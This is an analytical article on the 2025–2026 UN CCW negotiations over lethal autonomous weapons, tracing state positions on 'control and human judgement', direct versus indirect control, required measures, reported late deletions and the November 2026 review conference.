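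The argument is sound as long as the limits are firm, but the December draft made them recommendations and dropped the ban. When the detailed rules are weak, more depends on the general standard, so the choice of adjective matters more than Human Rights Watch acknowledged. In den Bosch raised a related concern in March 2025, when he told delegations that "constructive ambiguity" would not work here. Austria agreed, saying that such wording leaves future diplomats with problems the present ones could not solve.

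Tactics probably mattered at least as much. The United States, Russia and Australia all opposed "meaningful", so the phrase had no realistic chance of consensus. The alternatives to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" were a weaker phrase or none at all, and in March Stop Killer Robots was already urging states not to modify or remove it. Campaigners also saw the group's text as a step towards a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged states to adopt the draft then before them in "either its current form or a stronger one". The organisation still wanted references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people, but said these changes "can wait for negotiations".

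The older term stayed in use outside the drafting. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the group on 1 September 2025 that it should formulate prohibitions and obligations to "keep meaningful human control in the use of force". Human Rights Watch also used the phrase in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June. In the headline of a statement published on 18 November 2026, during the CCW's review conference, the ICRC called on states to act now to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

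## The dispute over direct control and the text adopted in September 2026

In May 2025, in den Bosch circulated a background paper on the formula and asked delegations whether direct control of an autonomous weapon is necessary or whether indirect control can sometimes be enough. Direct control means intervening while the weapon is operating, for example by calling off a strike. Indirect control means setting limits and making decisions beforehand. Human Rights Watch answered that the law need not require absolute human control, but found the question hard to answer without clearer definitions. In the paper, a kill switch seemed to count as direct control and pre-set limits as indirect control, but it was unclear whether these were the only examples.

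By the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, hardly any government was asking for constant direct control. Sri Lanka came closest, calling the word "indirect" a legal loophole. Most of the argument was about how much indirect control can achieve on its own.

### The August package

In den Bosch issued a new draft on 5 June and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. Its main requirement, in paragraph 36, was for "human judgement and control", without "context-appropriate". He sent further suggestions on 11 August. When the session opened, he reminded delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

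The suggestions reversed the phrase to "control and human judgement". Under a new second sentence, human beings exercise this control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack will comply with IHL. In den Bosch called the two sentences a package deal. He offered the reversal to governments that disliked the term "human control", and the second sentence was meant to balance it. Paragraph 37 listed factors to consider, and paragraph 38 listed practical measures.

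Delegates debated the package on 1 September. The United Nations (2026) has published automatic transcripts of the morning and afternoon sessions, but they are not official records.

### Whether control has to be human

Israel argued that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, suggests a person supervising the weapon continuously. In practice, it said, people may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom added that human control is only one part of the controls an armed force needs. The United States said that militaries have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these carry out what people have judged the law to require. Japan and South Korea also supported the reversal. India, which had wanted to drop "control" the year before, was now comfortable with the phrase.

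Finland mentioned one such automated control. Every weapon has a point after which its operator can no longer abort the attack, but an autonomous weapon's onboard software may still be able to. A missile that aborts its attack because it no longer recognises its target is under control in the American sense, even though no person is controlling it at that moment.

The critics feared this. Portugal said readers could take "control and human judgement" to allow control without a human in the loop. Pakistan argued that people always set the area, duration and target profile, so a text that attaches "human" only to "judgement" suggests a machine could control itself. Norway wanted people to be able to apply the results of their judgement to the weapon. It called even the old wording a major concession, but thought it gave better guidance on this.

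Egypt objected to the sequence because a person first judges what the law requires and then uses control to carry that out. If control comes first, Egypt said, a state might count a system as compliant because of its technical controls alone. Sri Lanka added that liability for war crimes depends on a person's intent and knowledge, which are harder to establish when control is purely technical. Japan agreed that judgement precedes control but still supported the reversal, so the sequence was probably not the main problem. China considered judgement part of human control, though it was willing to return to the old wording. Russia insisted on human control and judgement but wanted each state to choose the methods.

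The second sentence of the package addresses much of what Portugal and Pakistan said. If human beings exercise the control, a missile that breaks off an attack by itself is carrying out a decision someone made earlier. Greece, Spain, Canada and Bulgaria accepted the reversal on the understanding that this sentence would stay, and Germany said the content mattered more than the word order. But many delegations disliked how the sentence ended.

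### Whether a decision before launch is enough

The objections were to the condition "provided they determine". In the afternoon transcript (United Nations, 2026), Norway objected that the wording suggests a determination before activation is enough. Norway said that it sometimes is, but that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan warned that a commander who expected in good faith that the attack would be lawful could meet the condition without having any means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

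The United States, Israel and Russia thought the condition was too demanding. The United States said the law requires people to make certain judgements in good faith but does not require a specific determination of compliance, which is not always practical. Israel feared that states would have to make a determination for each use, contrary to the idea of indirect control. Russia asked who would decide whether a state had forecast the consequences correctly, and proposed deleting the clause.

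Ireland proposed replacement wording under which control could be direct or indirect and need not be constant, but people "must retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from standing in for human judgement indefinitely, because such a decision becomes less meaningful the longer the weapon operates. France, Brazil, Mexico and Austria were among those that saw merit in the proposal.

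Singapore objected that the proposal would not work in air defence, because incoming threats can arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. A capacity that lasts throughout the operation seemed to Singapore to imply constant human control, which it considered impossible in such cases and at odds with the notion of autonomy. Norway replied that it read the proposal to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

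Suppose a ship's officer switches on its missile defence after checking that the sky is clear of civilian aircraft. The law doesn't require a fresh judgement in the four seconds before the system shoots down a missile. But it does require one if an airliner approaches ten minutes later, and the officer then needs a way to stop the system from firing. Singapore's example is therefore compatible with the rule as Norway understood it. However, Ireland's wording did encourage the stricter reading. Germany, which otherwise liked the proposal, suggested cutting "throughout the operation of the system", and Finland wanted the same cut if the group took up the proposal.

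The ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. People must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ship's officer can do this by confining the system to one part of the sky. The navy in the earlier example, which releases an underwater drone for three months, would find it much harder.

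Later that afternoon the United States acknowledged Ireland's concern and proposed another measure. States would monitor the weapon and intervene where necessary, for example by calling off an attack or changing its target, but only "to the extent feasible". Pakistan had already said that the two sides were closer than they seemed, since the United States also wanted people to give effect to their judgements. It saw the remaining difference as one between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, an ability to act. This difference matters for the underwater drone, which would fail Ireland's test because it has no communication link. Under the American wording, the navy could answer that intervention was not feasible, even though it had chosen to build the drone that way.

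### A minimum or a menu

Paragraph 38 contained a shorter version of the earlier list of measures, A to E. The measures covered a responsible chain of command, limits on the weapon's effects, human authorisation for substantial changes to its mission, and timely deactivation. In den Bosch introduced them with "include inter alia" and deliberately avoided "must" and "should".

Turkey, South Korea, Czechia, Australia and Israel read this as a list of examples. India thought a state might adopt one or two of them. Ireland, Egypt and Belgium wanted the measures to be obligatory, and Ireland warned that if they became illustrative, the text would merely restate IHL. Norway called Robert in den Bosch's wording "quite clever" because it left open whether the measures were obligatory.

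The ICRC had a good argument for treating the list as a minimum. The measures are so general that a state can apply all of them to any autonomous weapon and vary the details. None fixes a maximum area or duration, and two require only that the user be able to limit the effects or deactivate the weapon.

The United States wanted a short list of required measures, followed by optional ones. It considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It found the word "can" too weak for the third, because the law requires people to limit the harm, not just to be able to. But it said that neutralising a weapon, or intervening while it operates, is sometimes not feasible.

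In den Bosch had also removed the limit on how many engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously, partly because the text already mentioned the scale of the operation. Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway saw it as a practical way to make the weapon stop until somebody authorises it again. Czechia replied that a system facing many incoming threats may need a large number of engagements in a very short time. That is a reason not to set a low limit, but it doesn't rule out having one, since the commander would choose the number and could make it 200. Italy worried that such a limit could lead to a proliferation of systems.

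The draft required "a human" to authorise changes to the mission. Belgium wanted to specify a human operating the system, because "a human" could be an employee of the manufacturer. Turkey was more concerned about weapons whose communications are jammed, which it thought must keep enough autonomy to defend themselves and complete the mission. China feared that this authorisation rule could lead to constant human control. It also found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive, and wanted to keep only the limit on types of target.

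### Whether the phrase adds to existing law

Turkey argued on 1 September that human control over force is not an established rule of customary law. Such a rule needs consistent state practice and a belief among states that the law requires it, and Turkey thought neither had developed far enough. The United States agreed that control and human judgement have no legal status of their own. It was willing to describe them as part of how states implement the rules on attacks, but not as a separate standard. Australia and Czechia said much the same.

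The ICRC also denied that it was asking for a new rule, but it argued that control over effects follows from rules that already bind every user of a weapon, so a state cannot treat it as optional. Denmark partly combined the two views. It found no explicit rule on human judgement and control in IHL, but thought that complying with IHL always requires some form of human involvement. Ireland added that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration when technology changes, so a text that went beyond repeating them served the treaty's purpose.

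Delegates also disagreed about which law the text should mention. In den Bosch had suggested "applicable international law, in particular IHL", while Turkey, Russia and Israel preferred IHL alone. The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the CCW's preamble. Norway preferred In den Bosch's broader wording but thought the American wording meant much the same, since it would include human rights law where it applies in wartime.

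On the last day, hours before the adoption, Turkey said in a statement for the United Nations record that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, took "must" in the text to reflect only obligations that a state already has. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The statement does not bind other governments.

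### The adopted text

In den Bosch told delegates on the evening of 1 September that they were "not in a very comfortable position" on these paragraphs. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft that he circulated two days later. On Friday 4 September he suspended the public meeting, recommended stopping the clock, and asked the member states to meet again at 7.30 that evening. Diplomats stop the clock to continue past a deadline without changing the official date. This probably explains why *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dates the agreement to Saturday, while the official date is Friday.

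EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), which characterises LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch stated for the record that a weapon meets this description if it picks its own targets from a class that people have defined, but not if people have chosen a particular formation themselves.

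He summarised the rest for the CCW's members the following week, according to a United Nations transcript. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". It also specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. The report therefore kept the reversed word order and the American reference to the law of armed conflict, but without the words "rules of", which Switzerland had suggested leaving out.

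"Context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped from the name of the standard. Cuba asked on 1 September to restore it to paragraph 36, but in den Bosch and Turkey both called the agreed standard "control and human judgement". The idea behind the adjective had by then moved to paragraph 37 of the August suggestions, which would have states consider the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The United States had objected to the adjective but welcomed paragraph 37 as a chance to spell out what other delegations meant by it. In den Bosch did not say in his summary whether the final report kept those factors.

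The paragraph numbers don't settle this either, because they changed in the last days. The rule on mission changes was 38(c) in August, and legal reviews were still in paragraph 39 when Mexico commented on them on 2 September, in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). Turkey's closing statement puts that rule at 36(d) and legal reviews at 37. The delegates had evidently cut or merged two earlier paragraphs, possibly including the one on context, and added or split a measure.

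### The reported late deletions

On 26 September *The Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards on the final day. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised the article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The *Post* relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had reviewed. The newspaper said the UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The two countries each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

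According to the *Post*, the deleted provisions required weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", states to consider ethics, and people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Earlier drafts and debates support the account of predictability and reliability. The July draft required both, as the ICRC's working paper shows, and delegates were still discussing them on 2 September. The summary of the adopted report by In den Bosch mentions neither, but refers to a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

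Human Rights Watch still counted ethical considerations among the draft's elements on 1 September. That same day, Russia openly proposed cutting the end of the measure on the chain of command, which contained them. Israel wanted a similar cut, and the American rewording of the measure also left ethics out. These demands therefore predated the last day and came from more than the two countries in the *Post*'s account.

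The third claim, that a review of targets was deleted, is harder to match to the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) mentions the review in its opening sentence, but the measures debated on 1 September did not require anyone to check each target. The closest provision was the legal assessment in the measure on the chain of command, which a commander could make once for a whole mission. Unless the draft of 3 September went further, the press reports overstate this deletion.

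Austria confirmed on the record that "a few delegations" had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. It did not name the delegations, so the attribution to the United States and Russia rests mainly on the *Post*'s sources. Austria still called the result a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) did too, but found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress.

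### The review conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's review conference, from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

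Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states wanted new law. The attempt failed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session in which Russia maintained its objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to American as well as Russian opposition.

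The conference instead gave states a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on LAWS, and left open whether it will be legally binding. The mandate lasts two years, according to *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026) by Semblen, a site that compares news coverage. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the 128 parties will keep talking until 2028.
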